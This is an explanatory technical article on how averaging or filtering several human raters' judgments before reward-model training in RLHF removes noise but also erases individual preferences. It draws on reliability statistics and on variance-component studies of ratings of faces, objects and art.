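# Averaging human ratings before reward training: noise removed and preferences lost

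## How several people's ratings become one reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so that people like its answers better. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, and paying people to judge every answer the model produces during training would cost too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which developers use in place of new human judgments for the rest of training.

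People who judge the same answer often disagree. Developers who collect several ratings of an answer usually merge them into one label before training. This label is easier to predict than any one person's rating because averaging cancels raters' careless errors and also removes differences in what they want from a chatbot.

### From judgments to a reward

Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x.

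They can fit that number in two ways. In the first, raters score each answer on a scale, and training minimises the squared error between the reward and the score s:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained reward models like this on scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. If k raters score the same answer, their average squared error splits into two terms:

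(1/k) Σ (r − sᵢ)² = (r − s̄)² + (1/k) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

Here s̄ is the mean rating. The last term measures how much the raters differ, and it does not depend on r. Training on the separate scores therefore pulls the reward toward the same number as training on the mean, but leaves a larger error. Part of the better fit to mean ratings comes simply from removing this term from the error.

In the second way, raters see two answers to one prompt and choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice:

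P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only differences matter, since adding a constant to every reward changes no probability. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y chosen) − r(x, y rejected))

over all the comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this loss for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots. They had each labeler rank between four and nine answers and broke every ranking into pairs.

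The reward then shapes the language model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers hold the process back with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, an unrestrained model can drift and exploit faults in the reward. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and answers, is

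r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the language model's probability of giving the answer, π₀ is that probability at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so when β is small, a modest lead in reward becomes a large lead in how often the model gives the answer.

### Merging the raters

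Suppose five people score two chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Answer A gets 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1. Answer B gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both have a mean of 3.2, so a squared-error reward model trained on means has the same target for both. Other ways of combining the scores do separate the answers, but which one ranks higher depends on the method.

| Way of merging | Answer A: 5, 5, 4, 1, 1 | Answer B: 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 |
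|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Majority vote on "4 or higher?" | yes | no |
| Vote share for "4 or higher" | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One random rater | 5, 4 or 1 | 3, sometimes 4 |
| Mean of the three closest ratings | 4.67 | 3 |
| Drop the answer if ratings differ by more than 2 | no label | 3.2 |

If the same five people, in the same order, chose between the two answers, the first three would take A and the last two would take B. A majority vote records a win for A and nothing else. The vote share records 0.6, and Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give the standard way to train on it. With p for the share and d for the difference in reward, the loss becomes

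−[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))]

which is smallest at d = log(p / (1 − p)), or about 0.405 for a vote of three to two. Drawing one rater at random leads to the same d on average over many draws, with more scatter. As Fang and colleagues point out, Bradley–Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking this gap. Five people who hardly care and choose on a whim may split three to two, and so may three enthusiasts and two people who dislike the answer intensely; the reward gap is 0.405 either way. It does not stay small in its effects. With β at 0.1, full optimisation would make A about 58 times as likely relative to B as it was at the start.

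Developers have only partly disclosed how they combine ratings. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Wang and colleagues complained in *HelpSteer2* that the Llama 2 developers disclosed little beyond having used more than a million comparisons. The best documentation comes with open datasets.

Nvidia's datasets average some ratings and drop others. For *HelpSteer2*, three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings in closest agreement and discarded an answer pair if those still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Answer A would lose its two ratings of 1 and enter training with an average of 4.67, close to the top of the scale.

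Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar rule to comparisons, which raters marked from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no zero. If the judgments were −3, −1, 2 and 3, they kept the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, and then dropped the item because those three had a spread of four. They also dropped items whose mean rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. Judgments of −1, −1 and 1 fall in this group, although a majority vote would have favored the first answer. The filtering raised agreement between raters from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, without changing any individual rating.

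Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Two Nvidia reports on working language models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), list HelpSteer3 among the training data for their generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving scores.

Using a single rater is at least as well documented. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, to save money. *ResponseRank* (2025) picks one of four available judgments at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", then tests its reward models against majority labels. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) report in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets contain either one annotator's judgment or one consensus label per item. Fang and colleagues likewise call the majority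 label the standard treatment of split votes. Vote share has so far been used mainly in research, including their own and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). The strictest form of dropping, which keeps only items with complete agreement, is also used mainly in research. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included it among the five treatments whose effects on training they compared in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*.

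### Five parts of a rating

To say what each of these rules removes, one needs an account of what a rating contains. A simple one has five parts:

rating = overall average + shared preference for the item + rater leniency + personal taste + occasion noise

Suppose a rater called Ana scores a chatbot's explanation of a spreadsheet error. The average rating across all raters and answers in the study is 3.4. The explanation is correct and easy to follow, and raters as a whole put it 0.9 above the average answer, which is the shared preference. Ana is strict and marks everything 0.5 lower than other people do, so her leniency is −0.5. The answer opens with a joke, which most raters don't mind, but Ana dislikes jokes in technical help and takes off another 0.8. This is personal taste, and she would take it off again next month. Finally, at the end of a long shift, she overlooks the last step and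 takes off 1 because she thinks the answer is incomplete, which is occasion noise. Her rating is 3.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 1.0 = 2, and it would have been 3 without the occasion noise.

Shared preference is relative to a population of raters, so a different group can rank the same answers differently. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT follows the preferences of their labelers and researchers more than any broader human values. Personal taste covers any departure from the shared preference that a rater repeats, whether or not the rater has a good reason for it. Xu and colleagues separate legitimate variation from annotation error, and they count misunderstood instructions as error. Under the definition used here, however, a rater who misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time looks like a rater with a personal taste.

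Ali and colleagues use a similar model to analyze ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Their regression has one term for the participant and another for the item, which roughly correspond to leniency and shared preference. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. This shift across all the answers counts as leniency shared by a group, and it does not show that men and women would rank the answers differently. The regression has no separate term for personal taste, and each person rated an answer only once, so the residual includes both taste and occasion noise.

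In a pairwise choice, the same person compares both answers, so their strictness or leniency applies to both and cancels out. The overall average rating cancels too. The choice still depends on how the two answers differ in shared preference, the rater's own taste, and noise.

### What a better fit leaves open

Averaging over k raters leaves the overall average and the shared preference as they were. If the raters are a fresh random draw for each item, it divides the variance of the other three parts by k, and it divides all three at the same rate:

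remaining variance = (leniency variance + taste variance + noise variance) / k

Suppose two groups of raters don't differ in leniency, but the first has a taste variance of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.2, while the second has the reverse. The mean of five ratings has a remaining variance of 0.2 in both groups, so a reward model that captures the shared preference will fit the means better than the individual ratings by the same amount in each. But most of the variance that averaging removed was differences in taste in the first group and noise in the second. Reliability measures that compare different raters' single ratings of an item can't separate taste from noise either; for that, researchers need the same person to rate the same item again.

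A few ratings per item are not enough to tell whether raters disagree because their preferences differ or because someone made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of social media posts each labelled by three people for hateful or offensive language, notes that a two-to-one vote could reflect a real difference in where people draw the line or one annotator misreading the post. Nvidia's teams write in *HelpSteer2* that raters may differ because of individual preferences, and in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that a wide spread suggests the task was too subjective or raters missed something important, but their filter treats both cases alike.

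### What a developer may want to predict

Whether the loss of personal taste is a defect depends on the developer's goal. A company that must give everyone the same answer and wants the highest mean rating can reasonably average out differences in taste, provided that its raters resemble its users.

A second target is the spread of opinion. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses the term "distributional pluralism" for matching a language model's range of outputs to that of a chosen population, and *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to train for it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* measures success by the squared difference between predicted and observed vote shares, instead of the usual agreement with the majority. But observed vote shares reflect noise as well as real differences in preference, so a developer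 who keeps every disagreement will overstate how divided people are.

Pairwise votes also don't determine the width of the spread. Fang and colleagues use a distributional reward model, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer instead of one number. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so the researchers add labels for whether an answer meets a low and a high quality threshold. These labels set the scale, but they come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they add no evidence about what the original raters thought.

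The third target is each person's own preference. This requires a personal reward model, which takes the rater as an input. *VALUEFLOW* uses the term "steerable pluralism" for a related aim, letting the user or developer set the perspective from which the language model answers. Such work requires data that show who gave each rating, because individual ratings cannot be recovered from a merged score. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets with several raters per item seldom keep each rater's label.

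In the earlier example, the mean rating is 3.2 whether all five people see answer A or all five see answer B. It rises to 4.2 if the first three see A and the last two see B. If the ratings reflect taste, a developer who keeps track of who likes what can gain that whole point. If they reflect occasion noise, the gain will vanish when the same five people rate the answers again.

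## Word-similarity ratings: why averaging improves fit

Researchers use human ratings to test programs that judge how similar two words are. One of the most widely used collections of these ratings is WordSim-353, which Finkelstein and colleagues published in 2001. Thirteen people each rated the same 353 word pairs from 1 to 10 for similarity of meaning. Researchers who use the benchmark take only the mean of the 13 ratings for each pair, a simple case of the merging that reward modelers do.

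Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, measured the reliability of those means. Reliability here is how closely a set of ratings would match a second set collected in the same way for the same items. In the original data it is 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers who use mean ratings usually publish only the figure for single ratings, which makes their data look less reliable than they are. The rise to 0.950 is real, but it follows from arithmetic that doesn't depend on why the 13 people disagreed.

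### Three ways to measure reliability

The most direct method is to collect the ratings again. Nobody could recreate the conditions of 2001, so Wong and Paritosh gathered two new sets on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and compared them with each other. They kept the original instructions and the 13 ratings per pair but limited how many pairs one person could rate. From each new set they drew k ratings per pair, averaged them, and measured how well the two lists of means agreed. Agreement was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with 13.

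The bootstrap needs only one set of ratings. For each word pair, a computer draws 13 ratings from the 13 that exist, returning each one before the next draw, so some ratings come up more than once and others not at all. Repeating this many times produces imitation datasets, and their means can be compared as if the datasets were replications. The result was 0.943 for one of the new sets and 0.953 for the original. The method probably gives slightly high results, because every imitation dataset draws on the same 13 ratings and so shares whatever was unusual about them.

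The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates reliability without resampling by comparing the spread of ratings within each item with the spread between items. ICC(1) is the reliability of a single rating, and ICC(k) is the reliability of the mean of k ratings. For the original data, they were 0.590 and 0.950. The ICC works only for numerical scores that people combine by averaging. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, so a developer who trains on majority labels would have to collect the ratings again or resample to estimate their reliability.

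### From the variance of a mean to Spearman–Brown

The ICC uses a simpler model of a rating than the five-part account given earlier. The rating of item i by rater j is

xᵢⱼ = μ + φᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, φ is the shared preference for the item, and ε is the remainder, which combines leniency, personal taste and occasion noise. Let S be the variance of φ across items and E the variance of ε. We can estimate E by averaging the variance of the ratings within each item. The variance of the item means is S + E/k, so subtracting E/k from it gives an estimate of S.

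The S + E/k holds as long as the raters' errors are independent. Now let a second panel of k people rate the same items. Their errors have nothing to do with those of the first panel, and the two means share only φ, which makes their covariance S. The correlation between the two panels' means is the covariance divided by the variance:

ICC(k) = S / (S + E/k)

For one rater this is ICC(1) = S / (S + E). If the variance of a single rating is 1, then S equals ICC(1) and E equals 1 − ICC(1). Substituting these, and multiplying top and bottom by k, gives

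ICC(k) = k·ICC(1) / (1 + (k − 1)·ICC(1))

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910, and psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test would become if it were longer. For the original word ratings it gives

13 × 0.590 / (1 + 12 × 0.590) = 7.67 / 8.08 = 0.949

which is within 0.001 of the published figure. For the new sets, a starting value of 0.574 gives 0.946, where Wong and Paritosh observed 0.940. They also set the formula a harder test. They estimated ICC(1) from only two ratings per pair and predicted the reliability of every panel size up to 13, and the predictions closely followed the values that they had needed 26 ratings per pair to measure.

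The gains shrink quickly. From 0.590 for one rater, a panel of five reaches 0.878, and eight more people add only 0.071.

### Two populations with the same fit

Courrieu, Brand-D'Abrescia and colleagues (2010) wanted to know whether theories of reading failed to predict how fast people recognise words because the theories were wrong or because the data were too noisy. In *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models*, they showed that if a model predicts the shared preference perfectly and nothing else, its squared correlation with the mean of k people's responses equals ICC(k). Squared correlation is the share of variance a model explains, so ICC(k) is also the best fit we can expect from any model of the shared preference.

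In two hypothetical populations of raters, single ratings have a variance of 1, of which shared preference accounts for 0.30. No rater in either population is stricter or more lenient than another. In the opinionated population, stable personal tastes account for another 0.30 and occasion noise for the remaining 0.40. Raters in the erratic population have no personal tastes, so the remaining 0.70 is noise.

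| Ratings averaged | Shared preference | Opinionated raters: taste + noise left | Erratic raters: noise left | Explained by a perfect model of shared preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.40 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.06 + 0.08 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.012 + 0.016 | 0.028 | 91% |

The model is the same in every row, and its fit triples in both populations only because averaging changes the target. Repeat ratings would distinguish the two populations, since the repeat correlation is 0.60 for the opinionated raters and 0.30 for the erratic ones. This matters to a developer because a model that captured each opinionated rater's taste could explain 60% of the variance in their single ratings, while no model could explain more than 30% for the erratic raters.

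The choice of target can also make a machine look better than people. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, tested an automatic scorer on recordings of people speaking English as a second language, which about 80 trained raters had scored for fluency. The reliability was 0.371 for one rater and 0.979 for the mean of all 80. The scorer correlated with that mean at 0.818, compared with only 0.62 for a typical rater, whose scores include personal taste and noise that the scorer's don't. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the raters', these figures imply that it would correlate at only about 0.50 with any one rater's scores.

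Researchers usually call the best possible correlation with a mean rating the "noise ceiling". *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of computer models of meaning, gives it as the square root of ICC(k), which agrees with Courrieu and colleagues. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives it as ICC(k) itself. ICC(k) is the expected correlation between two panels, which is too low a limit for a perfect model because the model has no rater noise of its own. With five raters in the example above, the limit is 0.83, not 0.68. The name "noise ceiling" is also misleading when raters have tastes, because taste then accounts for some of the variance that keeps a perfect model below 100% (43% of it for the opinionated raters).

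### Taste as error

In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus an error, X = T + E. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) contrasts this with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and which replaces the single error term with several, one for each source of variation. When the true score is an item's average value across raters, personal taste counts as error. In *Intraclass correlation*, Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explicitly define the error in measurements of patients as the sum of random error and "interaction", which means that one person's measurements depart from the general pattern on particular items. Courrieu and colleagues likewise mention that what they call random noise may include an interaction between item and participant.

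Statistical theory doesn't require this choice. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) starts from a model in which each person has their own true value, and only that person's variation from one trial to the next is error. In the earlier example, Ana took 0.8 off a spreadsheet answer because she dislikes jokes in technical help. That 0.8 is error under the ICC's model but part of her true score under the person-based model.

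A high ICC(k) therefore means that another panel of k people from the same population would produce nearly the same means. It doesn't mean that people agree. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.10, the mean of fifty still has a reliability of

50 × 0.10 / (1 + 49 × 0.10) = 5 / 5.9 = 0.85

Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, asked ten students how much the people in a set of photographs looked like the student's own mother or father, so the students had little reason to agree. For unfamiliar faces, two students' ratings correlated at 0.08 on average, yet the reliability of the ten-person mean was 0.48. They note that it would reach 0.90 with a correlation of 0.10 and 80 raters. The mean from such a panel would reliably measure how much a stranger looks like other people's parents, but would be no use to someone who wants to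 know about their own.

Kramer and colleagues' 0.48 is a value of Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists report more often than any other measure of reliability. For k raters who all score the same items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the raters' variances / variance of their summed scores)

Lee Cronbach introduced alpha in 1951 for test questions, and studies of ratings treat each rater as a question. If the raters' scores are unrelated, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances and alpha is 0. Alpha is the version of ICC(k) that ignores differences in leniency between raters. If one rater gives three items 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, alpha is 1, because both raters put the items in the same order with the same gaps. The ICC(1) of the simple model above is 0 for these scores, because it counts the two-point difference in strictness as error.

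The words "from the same population" also matter. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, studied 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. For coherence, the reliability of the mean rating was 0.79 for experts and 0.83 for crowdworkers, but the two means correlated at only 0.04. Experts' ratings depended on which system had written the summary, whereas crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article and showed no significant difference between systems. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause. The procedure may also have raised the experts' reliability, because they saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, and the ICC assumes independent errors. Still, a developer with only the crowdworkers' ratings would see a reliability of 0.83 and have no warning that experts would rank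 the summaries differently.

Wong and Paritosh hope that reporting the reliability of means will reduce the stigma attached to datasets on subjective matters such as emotion and toxicity, where individual raters seldom agree. That is fair if the question is whether someone else could reproduce the averages, but disagreement on subjective matters is especially likely to reflect differences in taste, and a reliability of 0.95 for the means could make those differences easy to overlook. They advise publishing the reliability of both single ratings and means, which is better than publishing either alone because readers can then see whether a panel is reliable due to its size.

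### Unequal raters and several factors

The Spearman–Brown formula treats raters as interchangeable. Composite reliability, which statisticians also call congeneric reliability, lets some raters follow the shared preference more closely than others. The model for rater j is

xⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼF + eⱼ

F is a single factor common to all the raters, with a variance of 1. The loading λⱼ is the strength with which rater j's scores follow it, and eⱼ is the remainder, with variance θⱼ. The reliability of the panel's mean is

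(Σλⱼ)² / [(Σλⱼ)² + Σθⱼ]

With equal loadings and equal remainders, this formula reduces to Spearman–Brown. If three raters, each with a variance of 1, instead have loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the loadings add up to 1.8 and the remainders to 1.74. The reliability is then 1.8²/(1.8² + 1.74) = 3.24/4.98, or 0.65. Alpha, which is exact only for equal loadings, gives 0.60.

The rater with the loading of 0.9 has a reliability of 0.81 alone, so averaging has made the measurement of F worse in this panel. Weighting each rater in proportion to λⱼ/θⱼ would raise the reliability to 0.83. Whether a developer should do so depends on why the third rater's loading is low. That rater may be careless, or may consistently want something else from an answer, in which case the weighting improves the fit by largely ignoring their preferences.

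A single factor may also be too few to describe the ratings. For example, 100 people might rate chatbot answers, half of them caring only about brevity and half only about warmth, with the two qualities unrelated. If taste explains 60% of the variance in each person's ratings and the rest is noise, the ratings of two people in the same group correlate at 0.6, and those of two people in different groups correlate at 0. Alpha for all 100 is 0.98, which might suggest that they are judging one thing, but their mean rating correlates at only 0.70 with each quality. That mean will be stable only as long as new panels contain the same mixture of people. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier warnings that researchers mistake a high alpha for evidence of a single factor. In this example, the correlations between pairs of raters would reveal the two groups, provided that each pair had rated enough of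 the same items.

Opposite loadings are worse. Suppose five raters like jokes, with a loading of 0.8, and five dislike them, with a loading of −0.8. The loadings add up to zero, so composite reliability is also zero, and the mean doesn't reflect jokes at all, even though they explain 64% of the variance in each rater's scores. Alpha for these ten raters is about −2, which makes no sense as a share of variance. When a question in a questionnaire has a negative loading, psychologists often find that it was worded the other way round, and they reverse its scores. But reversing a rater's scores would record everything that person dislikes as something they like.

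### Correcting for attenuation

Random errors in ratings weaken, or attenuate, their correlation with anything else. They add to the variance of the ratings without adding to the covariance. Spearman published a correction in 1904, which Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, give as

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

One study adapted the correction formula to compare how people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged facial expressions. Raters within each city disagreed a good deal, which would have lowered the agreement between cities even if the cities' averages had been identical. The formula assumes that errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. It does not remove real differences between groups. When applied to the experts and crowdworkers who rated summaries for coherence, it raises the correlation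 between their means only from 0.040 to 0.049.

Suppose a reward model correlates at 0.50 with single ratings whose ICC(1) is 0.30. The model gives an answer the same score every time, so its reliability is 1, and the corrected correlation is 0.50/√0.30, or 0.91. The same model would correlate at 0.75 with the mean of five raters and at 0.87 with the mean of 25, and both figures would also be 0.91 after correction. The correction is therefore useful for comparing results from datasets with different numbers of raters.

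The corrected figure of 0.91 shows that the model has captured nearly everything people want only if the raters differ through carelessness, as the erratic raters do. The opinionated raters differ in their tastes, and the correction treats those tastes as noise. It therefore raises the model's score to make up for preferences the model failed to predict. Dividing instead by the square root of their repeat correlation of 0.60 gives 0.65.

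Personnel psychologists have argued over the same choice for decades. When they test whether an exam predicts job performance, they often have only supervisors' ratings to go by. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) pooled earlier studies and found that reliability between two supervisors averaged 0.52 and was always lower than reliability across one supervisor's repeated ratings. It concluded that using the repeated-rating reliability to correct for rating error would bias research. If an exam correlates at 0.30 with one supervisor's ratings, correcting with 0.52 raises the correlation to 0.42.

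Murphy and DeShon objected in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000) that supervisors differ systematically, not randomly, so the correlation between their ratings does not measure reliability. Schmidt and colleagues replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* (2000) that classical theory can handle non-random error, and that Murphy and DeShon's position would leave psychology with no usable model of measurement. The disagreement depends largely on what the exam is supposed to predict. One supervisor's peculiar standards are error, however stable, if a company wants to know what supervisors in general would think of an applicant. But if it wants to know what the applicant's own supervisor will think, those standards are part of what it is trying to predict, and the correction removes too much.

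Even a company that accepts the correlation between supervisors as the right measure can't take its value from an average of other people's studies. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and estimated reliability at 0.65 overall, 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It recommends using figures from the same kind of job. Using 0.65 instead of 0.52 lowers the exam's corrected correlation from 0.42 to 0.37.

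## Faces, objects and random patterns: separating taste from noise

Two supervisors may disagree about an employee because they have different standards or because one of them was careless that day. Asking each to rate the employee again would help show which, because a disagreement over standards is more likely to persist. In a study published in 2020, researchers at Princeton University tried this approach on three kinds of pictures for which they expected very different results.

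The participants were 124 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Forty rated photographs of 50 faces, 40 rated 50 computer-generated objects, and 44 rated 50 patterns, each a grid of 10,000 squares in random colors. Each person answered "how beautiful is this?" on a scale from 1 to 7 for every image in their set, then rated them all again in a new order.

| | Faces | Objects | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
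| Repeat correlation | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Inter-rater correlation | 0.34 | 0.003 | −0.002 |

People who rated faces were fairly consistent with themselves and agreed with one another to some extent, so their taste was partly shared. People who rated objects were nearly as consistent with themselves, but one person's ratings didn't help predict anyone else's, so their preferences were real but individual. People who rated random patterns could hardly reproduce their own ratings, so they had almost no preferences to measure.

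The first round alone would not have separated the objects from the patterns, because two people's ratings were unrelated in both cases. Averaging a large panel's ratings would also have given every picture nearly the same score. This would have lost almost nothing for the patterns, but it would have removed nearly everything the raters cared about in the objects.

### Variance component analysis

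The Princeton researchers wanted to put a number on each part of a rating. Their method, variance component analysis, starts from the five-part account of a rating, with a subscript added for the occasion. The rating of item i by rater j on occasion t is

xᵢⱼₜ = μ + φᵢ + aⱼ + τᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

where μ is the overall average, φ the shared preference for the item, a the rater's leniency, τ the rater's personal taste for that item, and ε occasion noise. Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model. It is crossed because every rater rates every item. The effects are random because the analysis treats these raters and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each part varies, instead of a fixed value for each person and picture.

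Call the four variances S (shared preference), L (leniency), T (taste) and N (noise). If the parts are independent, they follow from comparing ratings that have different things in common:

| Ratings compared | What they have in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same item, different raters | shared preference | S |
| Same rater, different items | leniency | L |
| Same rater, same item, different occasions | shared preference, leniency, taste | S + L + T |
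| A single rating with itself | everything | S + L + T + N |

The first row gives S and the second gives L. Subtracting both from the third leaves T, and subtracting the third from the fourth leaves N. If each person rates each item only once, the third row is missing, and subtracting S and L from the fourth leaves only the sum T + N. More raters make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't separate T from N.

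In practice, software fits all the components at once. The Princeton model also had terms for the round of rating, in case everyone became stricter the second time or changed their view of a particular picture. In a longer version of the experiment, these terms explained little of the variation in ratings.

The item component contains whatever raters have in common. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* explains that if every judge found smiling faces more attractive, that effect would belong in this component. The taste component contains anything a rater repeats about a particular item, including things people wouldn't ordinarily call taste. In Kramer and colleagues' ratings of parental resemblance, most of the stable variation fell into the taste component because the students had different parents.

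Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, published a full set of components. They had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, and repeat the task a week later. About half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

| Share of total variance | Artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared preference | 15.9% | 44.7% |
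| Personal taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater leniency | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Occasion noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

For the artworks, individual taste was about three times as large as shared preference and about twice as large as noise. Averaging would remove that taste along with the noise, yet Cronbach's alpha was 0.92.

Ordinary correlations provide a check on these components. Leniency shifts all of a person's ratings equally, so it doesn't affect a correlation across items. The repeat correlation should therefore be close to (S + T)/(S + T + N), which is 0.73 for the artworks and 0.79 for the faces. Leder and colleagues observed averages of 0.71 and 0.80, although these include the women who rated under a different instruction.

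Leniency is harder to interpret. If two people rank all the pictures identically but one rates them two points higher, that person may use the scale more generously or may get more pleasure from every picture. The ratings are the same either way, and repeating them doesn't help because the gap should return in both cases. The Princeton researchers found a sizeable leniency component for the random patterns, even though people had almost no repeatable preference among them. People can evidently have a habit of rating high or low without having much of an opinion about what they are rating, which gives some reason for caution about the pleasure explanation.

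### The beholder index

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, used these components to ask whether beauty is in the eye of the beholder. Psychologists had reported high values of alpha for ratings of attractiveness and concluded that people largely share their standards. Hönekopp objected that alpha could not support this conclusion, and proposed an index of how much of the stable variation is private:

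b₁ = T / (T + S)

b₂ = (T + L) / (T + L + S)

The first version, b₁, treats leniency as a meaningless difference in how raters use the scale, while the second, b₂, counts it as taste. In both, 0 means raters' stable preferences are entirely shared and 1 means they are entirely private. Neither formula includes noise. In three experiments with different sets of faces and raters, private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. For Leder and colleagues' artworks, b₁ was 0.74 and b₂ was 0.79; for their faces, b₁ was 0.36 and b₂ was 0.44.

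The index distinguishes the opinionated raters from the erratic ones, even though their ICC(k) values were identical. Shared preference accounts for 0.30 of the variance in both populations. Individual taste accounts for another 0.30 among the opinionated raters only, and the rest is noise in both populations.

| | Opinionated raters | Erratic raters |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
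| Repeat correlation | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Beholder index b₁ | 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 | 0/0.30 = 0 |
| Most that a model of shared preference could explain | 30% | 30% |
| Most that a personal model could explain | 60% | 30% |

Neither population varies in leniency, so b₂ equals b₁. No model can predict the part of a rating that the rater would not give again, so the repeat correlation limits how much a personal reward model could explain. The highest possible correlations with single ratings are √0.60, or 0.77, and √0.30, or 0.55.

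When leniency plays no part, b₁ can also be found without fitting a model:

b₁ = 1 − inter-rater correlation / repeat correlation

Both correlations in the index must refer to the same kind of score. The Princeton researchers averaged each person's two ratings before comparing people, which halves the noise variance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, such averages of faces would have a repeat correlation of about 0.77, not 0.62. The index is then 1 − 0.34/0.77, or 0.56, close to the value of roughly 0.54 from their full analysis. Dividing by 0.62 would have given 0.45 and reversed the conclusion about which was larger, individual taste or shared preference. For the objects, the index is almost exactly 1. It would also be near 1 for the patterns, but that means little because it describes how a tiny amount of stable variation divides between taste and shared preference, so the repeat correlation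 has to be checked before the index is interpreted.

### Squared correlations give a different share

Germine and colleagues introduced another index in 2015. They calculated the shared part of the reliable variation by dividing the average squared correlation between raters by the average squared correlation between each rater's first and second ratings. By this index, 64% of the reliable variation in ratings of the Princeton faces was private, about ten percentage points more than by the beholder index.

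The opinionated population shows where such a gap comes from. Ignoring differences between individual pairs, the squared index gives a shared part of 0.30²/0.60², or 25%, while the beholder index gives 50%. Two people's stable preferences correlate at 0.50 in this population, so one person's preferences could predict 0.50², or 25%, of the variation in the other's. The shared component makes up half of each person's stable variation, but each person's preferences also contain private taste, which makes them an imperfect guide to that component.

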